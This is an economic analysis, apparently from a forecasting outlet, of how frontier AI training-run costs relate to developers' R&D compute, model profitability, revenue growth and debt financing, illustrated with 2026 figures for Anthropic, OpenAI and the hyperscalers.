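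Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI requires a further adjustment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute this uses, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models. Under the same arrangement, Anthropic's R&D share for 2025 would have been about 67% instead of 60%. The other large American developers are even harder to compare, because Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI get their compute from parent companies that also use AI chips for other purposes.

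Staff used to make up a much larger share of the cost. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, energy 2–6%, and research staff most of the rest. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, but the staff share hardly changed because the number of credited contributors also rose, from 25 to 284.

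At Anthropic, compute spending has recently grown much faster than pay. Dina reports personnel costs of $1.711 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion of stock-based pay. That was 15% of combined spending on staff and compute, down from 25% the previous quarter. These totals cover the whole company, including compute for customers, so they aren't directly comparable with Cottier's figures for single models. A falling staff share frees up money for compute, but not indefinitely. If compute rises from 60% to 85% of a fixed budget, compute spending grows by a factor of 1.4. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, that increase would take three months.

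### From the compute bill to the largest run

Two shares link a company's compute bill to the cost of its largest training run:

final-run cost = total compute spending × R&D share × largest run's share of R&D compute

For example, suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute in one year. It uses 60% of that for R&D, and its largest run takes 10% of the R&D compute, so the run costs $600 million. The next year it spends $40 billion, but the R&D share falls to 50% and the largest run's share to 6%, so the run costs $1.2 billion. Total spending has quadrupled and R&D compute has grown by a factor of 3.3, while the cost of the largest run has only doubled. In orders of magnitude, the rise of 0.60 in total spending is partly offset by falls of 0.08 in the R&D share and 0.22 in the run's share, which leaves a rise of 0.30 in the run's cost.

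The formula works only if every term covers the same period and uses the same prices. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips, so their bills include the cloud companies' profit margins, which Epoch AI's preferred estimates of training cost leave out. Dividing such an estimate by a rental bill would understate the training run's share of spending.

There is little direct evidence on the largest run's share. Cottier and colleagues used a range of 1.2 to 4 for the ratio of development compute to final-run compute, which implies a share of 25% to 83%. But that is the final run's share of the compute for a single model, and a large company develops several models at once and does research that isn't tied to any of them. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, so all of that year's final runs together must have used less than half of it.

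Based on the filing, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models, would account for roughly 3% of the at least $4.5 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute in the first half of the year. Such a run costs about $140 million at rental prices. The largest run's share could be well above 3%, because a few models may have exceeded the limit.

A falling share would explain how Anthropic's compute spending could keep growing so fast while most of its models stayed far smaller than Grok 4. Lack of money probably doesn't explain their size. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in nine months, and a run that continued the earlier trend would have cost $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion by Epoch AI's method, or perhaps twice that at rental prices. Anthropic may have preferred to run experiments, or lacked enough chips in one place.

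A small share also means that the cost of the largest run could rise suddenly. If the company in the example raised the run's share from 6% to 30%, the cost would grow fivefold without any increase in total spending. Because the share can't exceed 100%, the cost can't grow much faster than total compute spending over a decade, though it could grow far faster or far more slowly over a year or two.

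### Where a training run begins and ends

Using the formula also requires deciding which computation counts as part of the largest run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper about using compute to decide which models to regulate, recommended counting only the large pre-training run. This fits the known statistical relationships between compute and performance, and it avoids a new measurement each time a developer fine-tunes the model. The convention has become less useful as developers spend more on the stages after pre-training.

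In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which is technically the same process as answering a customer's question. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training typically has several stages, which combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). A developer may repeat a stage, or abandon one and return to an earlier version of the model, so it can be unclear which stages were part of the final run and which were experiments.

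Synthetic data causes a similar problem, because several models can share it. A developer might spend $300 million on pre-training a model, $200 million on its reinforcement learning and $400 million on generating data for this model and three others. The model's training cost would be $300 million counting only pre-training, $500 million with reinforcement learning added, $600 million with a quarter of the data cost as well, and $900 million with all of it.

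Long-running AI agents also blur the distinction between R&D and inference. When an agent spends days writing code or running experiments for its developer, the computation is technically inference, but its purpose is R&D. Its work may improve the next model, through better methods or new training data, without being part of any training run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and safety work about 6%. One week is a short sample when a large training run can last for months, and neither figure gives the largest run's share of that compute.

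### The case for forecasting R&D compute

Forecasters can avoid these problems by projecting a company's total R&D compute instead of the cost of its largest run. The total is the same whether the developer assigns a synthetic dataset to one model, four or none. It also includes the experiments that produce algorithmic progress, so it doesn't show a false slowdown when a developer moves money from its final run to experiments.

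*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Anthropic's R&D compute has grown faster than that, so on this pattern the company could develop more such innovations every year, even if its final training runs stayed the same size. But Barnett thinks limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically. If many useful ideas need little compute to develop, R&D compute is only a loose guide to algorithmic progress.

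R&D compute should also be easier for outsiders to check than most aspects of AI research. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It plans to give independent evaluators inside the company access to internal data to monitor measures such as compute allocation. The public may still see only part of what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this kind of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster.

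The main objection to using R&D compute is that its link to capability is poorly understood. Researchers have measured how a model's performance improves with its training compute, but they have no similarly well-tested relationship for a company's whole research budget. The budget also covers abandoned projects, and two rival companies that spend $10 billion each will repeat many of each other's experiments. A forecaster who expresses the requirement for transformative AI as the FLOP in one training run would still need to know what share of R&D compute that run uses.

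R&D compute is nevertheless the better starting point for a forecast of spending, because company accounts can put bounds on it and it depends less on how a training run is defined. Anthropic's accounts give a rough lower bound on how fast it grew. The company's R&D compute was $4.1 billion in 2025 and more than half of $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, it grew at least 2.8 times a year. If all the compute spending that didn't go to serving customers went to R&D, it grew more than 4 times a year.

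The forecaster can then treat the largest run's share as a separate unknown, perhaps between 3% and 30%, which makes the cost of the run uncertain by a factor of ten. If R&D compute grows fourfold each year and the share stays constant, the date at which the largest run reaches a given cost is uncertain by about 1.7 years.

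## Economic theory of when a larger training run is worth its price

Anthropic could have paid for much larger training runs than most of its 2026 models received. In theory, a developer should keep enlarging a run until the last dollar spent adds only one dollar of expected profit. The growth rate of training costs then depends on how fast that level of spending changes.

### The break-even condition

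A model's gross profit is its revenue minus the cost of serving it. Suppose a run that costs *C* produces a model with a gross profit of π(*C*) a month, and that better models take its customers after *L* months. The run breaks even if *L* × π(*C*) is at least *C*. But a run can break even and still be too big, because the last part of the spending may not have paid for itself. Total profit is highest where:

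*L* × π′(*C*) + *F*′(*C*) = 1

Here π′(*C*) is the extra monthly gross profit from one more dollar of training, and *F*′(*C*) is what that dollar contributes to later models.

In an invented example that ignores later models, a small run costs $400 million and earns a gross profit of $100 million a month. A large run costs $800 million and earns $140 million a month.

| Months the model stays competitive | Small run, profit after training cost | Large run, profit after training cost | Best choice |
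|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $800 million | $880 million | Large run |
| 6 | $200 million | $40 million | Small run |
| 3 | –$100 million | –$380 million | Neither |

If the model stays competitive for six months, the large run still breaks even, but its second $400 million brings in only $240 million. The large run is the better choice only if the model stays competitive for more than ten months. A shorter lifetime also lowers the maximum a developer can spend without making a loss. For a model that earns $100 million a month, that limit falls from $1.2 billion at twelve months to $300 million at three.

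If spending 1% more on training always raises lifetime gross profit by ε%, with ε below 1, the most profitable amount to spend is ε times lifetime gross profit. Training costs should then grow as fast as the gross profit developers expect from each model. For costs to keep tripling every year, expected gross profit has to triple every year too, unless ε rises or developers have reasons to spend more than they can earn back from a single model.

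### What determines a model's earnings

Training a model has diminishing returns. According to scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying compute again. Returns may diminish especially fast in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses an estimate that raising a score from 20% to 80% with reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. Epoch AI is reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this estimate because it relies on a few points from charts without numbers on the compute axis, and because better algorithms can make performance rise much faster with compute.

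A small improvement in performance can be worth a lot of money. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability, roughly what the frontier gains in a year, multiplies a model's share of usage by about fifteen.

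Customers who respond this strongly to quality also leave quickly. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up and 96% within a year, and newer models from rivals took about four fifths of what it lost. Market growth partly offsets this. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the market grows 2.7- to 4.5-fold a year, a model's lifetime revenue is worth only six to eight months of sales at the rate it reaches shortly after launch. With a gross margin of 60%, the model then has to reach annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost to recover that cost, or about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion for a $500 million run.

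OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, and large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data. Lifetimes also vary by use. A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks for programming but didn't decline for translation. A developer with loyal customers can therefore justify a larger run than these figures suggest.

Expected use also matters because extra training can make a model cheaper to serve. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training lets it reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference, it can use 10 units for each and cut the total from 101 to 20. In general, if *β* orders of magnitude of extra training save *α* orders of magnitude of inference, the split that uses the least compute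 gives training a share of *α*/(*α* + *β*). Training spending should therefore rise roughly in line with expected use, as long as the trade-off holds. However, most individual techniques can shift compute by only about one order of magnitude, and developers have to guess demand before they train.

The term *F*′(*C*) covers the data, methods and infrastructure that a developer carries into later models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than a single model loses its share. A model that loses money can therefore be worth building. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its flagship, less than half of what it spent on R&D in the previous four months. They argue that such a model can still help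 attract customers and investors, and that its research feeds into the next model.

That argument could excuse almost any loss, since outsiders can't observe the value carried forward. But the LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* explains how fast growth can produce losses even in a sound business. With a 50% gross margin, a company that uses half its compute to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it can use for R&D. Now suppose its compute must triple next year, and this year's R&D compute must match next year's compute for customers. R&D alone would then need 1.5 times all the compute the company has now. On this account, the losses come from scaling up and should shrink when growth slows.

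Leading also benefits competitors. Epoch AI points out that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the expensive experiments.

### Whether better algorithms reduce spending

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that cheaper training would raise spending in two ways. Each dollar would buy a better model, making large runs more lucrative, and businesses would substitute cheaper AI services for other inputs, such as human labour. In early 2025, many commentators concluded instead that AI companies would need fewer chips, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model had matched Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of the training compute.

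Under the break-even condition, if better algorithms multiply the effective compute from each dollar by *S*, the best training cost is multiplied by *S*^(ε/(1 − ε)). When *S* is 3, the best cost triples if ε is 0.5 but rises by only about a third if ε is 0.2. With the same *S*, a developer that wants only a fixed level of capability would cut its spending by two thirds.

This calculation assumes that rivals do not improve. If every developer adopts the same methods, none gains market share, so the extra revenue has to come from customers using more AI. The argument therefore depends on how much unmet demand remains. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000 as computing became cheaper, then declined as a share of the economy even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as a person with one smartphone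 has little use for a second.

Epoch AI expects that efficiency gains won't reduce spending on AI if AI can automate labour, because workers' pay is about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware only 0.6%. It also notes that spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This shows that efficiency gains don't always reduce spending, but spending might have risen for other reasons. The Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption, doesn't settle the question either, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption.

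### Waiting for cheaper chips

A developer could also save money by training later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper, showed that a scientist with a fixed budget can finish a long calculation sooner by waiting to buy a computer. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, waiting is faster for any calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machines.

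Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applied this reasoning to AI. For a given release date, a longer run has more time to compute but must start earlier, with worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of a run of length *D* is proportional to *D* × e^(–*gD*), which is greatest when *D* = 1/*g*. Chips alone were improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, so the optimal length was about three and a half years. Epoch AI later updated the study's estimate for the case in which algorithms also improve. With algorithms improving about threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the optimum was 8.6 months. Frontier runs were lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year and would reach that length around 2027.

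This reasoning implies a limit on the length of a training run, but competition is also a strong reason not to delay a model's release. A defence of the limit that appears with the LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* accepts that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

The estimates by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between launching a model now and waiting. A developer that waited six months could buy its chips for about 14% less. But the frontier would have advanced by then, so the model would get about a quarter of the market share it would otherwise have had. Even if the market doubled in that time, revenue would be half as large. Better algorithms and cheaper chips together could halve the training cost, but with revenue halved too, so would profit.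 Falling chip prices alone are therefore a weak reason to wait, at least where customers switch as easily as on OpenRouter.

### When rivals race

Competition can also push spending above the level that maximizes developers' combined profit. For example, two developers might each expect $1 billion in gross profit, and a $300 million upgrade might let either take $500 million of that from the other. Each is better off upgrading whatever its rival does, but if both upgrade, neither gains customers and each ends up $300 million worse off than if neither had.

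Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in a model of the AI market based on their estimates. In the model, competing developers release new AI systems more often than a cartel would, but less often than would be best for developers and customers combined. The profit that a developer takes from rivals by improving its system is only about three quarters of the benefit that customers receive without paying for it. This calculation excludes harm to anyone else, including any risks from more capable AI, so it can't show that society as a whole would gain from a faster race.

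Competing developers don't necessarily keep escalating their spending, either. *Power Couple?* (2026), a theoretical study of two developers who choose how capable to make their models and then set prices, finds that competition can make revenue rise more slowly with capability than it would for a monopoly, which lowers ε and weakens the case for a larger run. Zhang and colleagues likewise find that a rival's improvement reduces the value of further improving any model with less than 68% of the market, which includes every model in their data. Competition may therefore raise the level of spending without making it triple every year. Developers would need another reason to keep escalating, such as a belief that whoever leads when AI becomes transformative will keep the lead.

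### Why GATE recommends so much more investment

A developer counts only its own profits. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, estimates how much the whole world should invest in AI. It has three linked parts:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute.
2. Training with more effective compute allows AI to perform a larger share of the tasks in the economy. The share rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If five orders of magnitude separate the start of significant automation from full automation, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the tasks that people still did at the start.
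3. The remaining compute runs "digital workers", which raise output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models a planner who knows how automation will unfold and chooses the AI investment that most benefits households over time. The optimum for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Actual investment was about 0.2% of world output, based on Epoch AI's description of 10% as roughly 50 times the current level. The optimum is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes even slightly earlier full automation very valuable.

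Bottlenecks in building chips and factories don't explain the gap, because GATE already includes them as adjustment costs and its planner still invests trillions. If new chips equal *x* times the existing stock and the model's scale parameter is 1, their average cost rises by a factor of ((1 + *x*)^χ – 1)/(χ*x*). With χ set to 3 for illustration, doubling the stock within a year makes each new chip 2.3 times as expensive, and quadrupling it makes each 7 times as expensive.

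Potlogea and Ho tested two other explanations for the gap between the model's investment and actual investment. Companies may underinvest in research because others benefit from it, but reducing the perceived returns to research by a factor of ten barely changed the model's investment in 2025. They then added uncertainty by assuming a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. This lowered the model's investment to about 15% of world output, still some 75 times the actual share. On a log scale, the two changes together account for only about a tenth of the gap.

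Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main cause of the rest. They suggest possible causes such as future regulation and taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, investors' dislike of unfamiliar risks, and errors in the model itself. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, criticised its assumption that human labour and AI complement each other to a fixed degree. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls the $25 trillion result dubious and argues that uncertain returns prevent investors from scaling up all at once. GATE also has no competing companies. Its planner counts everything that households gain from AI, whereas a developer's spending is limited by what customers and investors will pay.

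If investors hold back mainly because they doubt that AI can automate most work, clear evidence that it can would make spending on training grow faster. If developers expect to keep only a small part of the value they create, the same evidence would have much less effect.

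## Revenue and financing

Developers' revenue reflects how much of AI's value they capture. At OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue has recently grown about as fast as spending on compute, or faster. Training costs can keep rising at their past rate if that continues, or if investors and lenders cover a widening gap between spending and revenue.

### The record up to autumn 2026

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled to a full year). The total tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion in January 2026 to $105 billion in August, a pace of about sevenfold per year. Using the total avoids counting customers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic as growth. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much, according to Epoch AI's *The finances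 of AI*.

More detailed third-quarter figures came out in November. Anthropic's are from its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's are from press reports about what it told investors, compiled in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
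| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth in the second quarter | 144% | 18% |
| Growth in the third quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | –109% |

Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the revenue gap between them is smaller than it looks. Their combined revenue grew by about 75% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. That slower rate would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year.

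Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term compute, but it also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) had predicted in July, in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, that profit would exceed $1 billion, which was right only if the donation charges are excluded. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes. OpenAI's losses use up more cash. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, although it shrank relative to revenue.

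Growth seems to have slowed further during the autumn. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, or about $5.4 billion in revenue that month. To reach $17.0 billion for the quarter, it needed an average of only $5.8 billion in August and September. This is a rough inference, since companies calculate run rates differently. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. That was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

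### One surge or a series of them

You and Bye, writing in August, thought the year's acceleration could be temporary. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for many customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Once most of those customers have adopted them, revenue growth may slow again, as it did after ChatGPT. GPT-3 had earned OpenAI tens of millions of dollars a year at most. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

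Alternatively, each step in capability could make AI useful for another kind of work and start a new wave of adoption. Coding agents would be one such wave, and others would follow when AI can manage large projects or do most office work. On this view, revenue can keep multiplying as long as models keep improving, whereas the spread of existing models (diffusion, in You and Bye's terms) slows after a few years.

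Both accounts fit the surge in total revenue in early 2026, so a breakdown by type of work would help distinguish them. If coding agents caused a one-time surge, revenue growth from programming should fade, and other uses shouldn't make up for it. If new capabilities keep creating demand, spending outside programming should rise, and existing customers should spend more after each major release. Data on usage would also help, since price cuts can hide growing use. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

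The autumn figures fit a single surge better, but they are weak evidence for one. OpenAI had a slow second quarter and then grew by almost half in the third, so two flat months may mean little. A shortage of compute can also hold revenue down while demand is growing. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's capacity was falling behind demand, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages.

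If the combined run rate kept tripling each year from $100 billion, it would match today's world economy in about six years. From this, You and Bye conclude that growth must slow within six years unless AI reshapes the whole economy. They don't consider the extrapolation a reasonable forecast. Revenue can therefore support a yearly tripling of training costs for only a few years before either growth slows or AI reshapes the economy.

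### How long spending can outgrow revenue

If spending grows faster than revenue, the ratio of spending to revenue has to rise:

ratio after *t* years = ratio today × (yearly spending factor ÷ yearly revenue factor)^*t*

If there is a highest ratio that investors will accept, the time until the developer reaches it is:

*t* = log(highest ratio ÷ ratio today) ÷ (log spending factor – log revenue factor)

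Anthropic's revenue leaves it more room to increase compute spending than it had a year ago. Its compute spending was about 1.5 times its revenue in 2025, but only 0.57 times in the first nine months of 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts revenue for those nine months at $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure for a year earlier. That is faster growth than even a yearly quadrupling of compute spending. But the ratio of compute spending to revenue has started to rise again, from 0.48 in the second quarter to 0.58 in the third.

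Suppose Anthropic's compute spending goes on quadrupling each year from that ratio of 0.58.

| Revenue growth per year | Years until compute spending equals revenue | Years until it is twice revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2× | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.5× | 0.6 | 1.3 |

A developer can sustain the spending in the right-hand column for a while. OpenAI's total adjusted costs were 2.1 times its revenue in the third quarter and 2.5 times in the second. But the same ratio gets harder to finance as a company grows. A developer that spends twice its revenue needs $1 billion a year in outside financing when its revenue is $1 billion. With $200 billion of revenue, it would need $200 billion a year, about two and a half times what the largest stock-market listing in history raised. The highest ratio that investors accept is therefore likely to fall over time, so the right-hand column is probably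 too generous.

The cost of the largest training run can outgrow revenue for longer than total compute spending can, because it starts from a much smaller share. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at about $140 million, would cost 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A $2.9 billion run, roughly the cost implied by the faster of the earlier trends, would cost about 4%. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year while revenue doubles, it would reach 30% of revenue in about nine years starting from $140 million, or about three and a half years starting from $2.9 billion. A single run would then use roughly half of the company's compute budget, if the budget stayed at its current share of revenue. Revenue therefore limits total compute spending fairly tightly within a few years, but limits the largest run only loosely.

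### Who covers the gap

Investors have so far paid high prices for shares. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was also raising $26 billion privately at the same price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story. It could therefore raise more than $107 billion in total by selling about 7% of its shares.

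That price doesn't require revenue to keep tripling. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. To reach that range from the third-quarter rate, revenue would have to multiply by only 1.5 to 1.6 each year. Scaling the range in proportion to the $1.5 trillion valuation raises the yearly multiple to 1.7 to 1.8. Growth that satisfies shareholders could thus be too slow for Anthropic to keep quadrupling its compute spending for much more than a year without a large and rising subsidy.

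Selling shares is also an unreliable way to raise money. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, and calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. OpenAI may already find it harder to sell shares. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of the company's heavy spending on compute, and Brookhart and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027.

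Debt allows a developer to use chips years before it has paid for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of it behind one Anthropic project, which the company announced in November 2025 when its run rate was below $9 billion. The chip part of the deal works as follows:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, in about 16 stages as equipment arrives.
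2. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

At 6% interest, equal payments on $34.5 billion over five years would come to about $8 billion a year, so in the first year Anthropic can use equipment worth more than four times what it pays. This helps most while a company is growing. Once it has signed similar leases several years in a row, it owes payments on all of them in the same year.

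Broadcom's guarantee made the loan cheaper. The largest guaranteed part pays investors 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. Epoch AI points out that this difference overstates what the guarantee is worth, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first. Google gives similar support to five data-centre projects with another $15.2 billion of debt. It has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings on Anthropic's behalf, stops paying.

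Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders committed much of the money for Anthropic's project before the company's revenue jumped in 2026, so they were not just reacting to its success. Still, this is only one project, and a favourable case, because Anthropic turned out to be the fastest-growing developer. The deal also relied on guarantees from financially much stronger companies, and it is unclear how much more they could guarantee. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of similar deployments through 2028. If these used the same proportions of debt and guarantees as the first deal, they could require up to $690 billion of debt and $580 billion of guarantees from Broadcom.

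By contrast, The Information's introduction to a panel on AI financing describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck. The panellists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which build data centres and rent out AI chips. Each view may be right about different companies. Borrowing is much easier with Google or Broadcom backing the loan, and smaller firms may be short of money while Anthropic is not.

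### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments outside that total.

Anthropic's near-term obligations are manageable. The Associated Press reports that $70 billion is due within twelve months, which is close to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and would have about $250 billion with the money from its listing and private share sale. Paying the other $825 billion in obligations depends on revenue that Anthropic doesn't yet have.

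Some compute contracts are less firm than their headline value suggests. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites one from SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying less than $4 billion at any time, but it could also lose the capacity just as quickly. An announced deal that can be cancelled adds little certainty to forecasts of training budgets, unlike a long binding contract, which makes spending more likely to continue even if revenue disappoints.

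### The largest cloud companies run short of cash

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle initially provide much of the money for developers' compute, building data centres and buying chips before anyone uses them. They used to pay for this out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to their accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that capital expenditure grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, capital expenditure would match operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Choosing a different starting date moves the crossing between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about one quarter.

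On the same trends, Oracle was already spending more than its operating cash flow, Amazon was about to, and Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

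Once capital expenditure exceeds operating cash flow, further growth depends on cash reserves, borrowing or new shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon had sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also describes a shift towards large leases. If capital expenditure kept growing by 70% and cash flow by 23%, the formula used for developers implies that spending would be twice operating cash flow about two years after the crossing. Analysts expect slower growth. The forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* show spending rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly flat until 2030.

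### Whether this is a bubble

Some critics doubt that the demand is real, because suppliers invest in their own customers, and money that comes back as purchases can make a supplier's sales look healthier than they are. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $20 billion of it tied to milestones, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. An Anthropic funding announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the investors.

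In Anthropic's case, the size of Amazon's investments counts against the strongest version of this criticism. The new investment would cover at most a quarter of the contract. Including earlier rounds, Amazon has invested or promised about $33 billion, roughly equal to Anthropic's sales over nine months. The circular deals still concentrate risk, because Amazon would lose both its investment and a major customer if Anthropic failed.

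The criticism that returns remain unproven is harder to answer. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cites a calculation by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that AI would need $600 billion of annual revenue to justify the infrastructure spending, compared with an actual $50 billion to $100 billion. The investment bank Jefferies also warned of overinvestment. It expected AI infrastructure to take 92% of the big American cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

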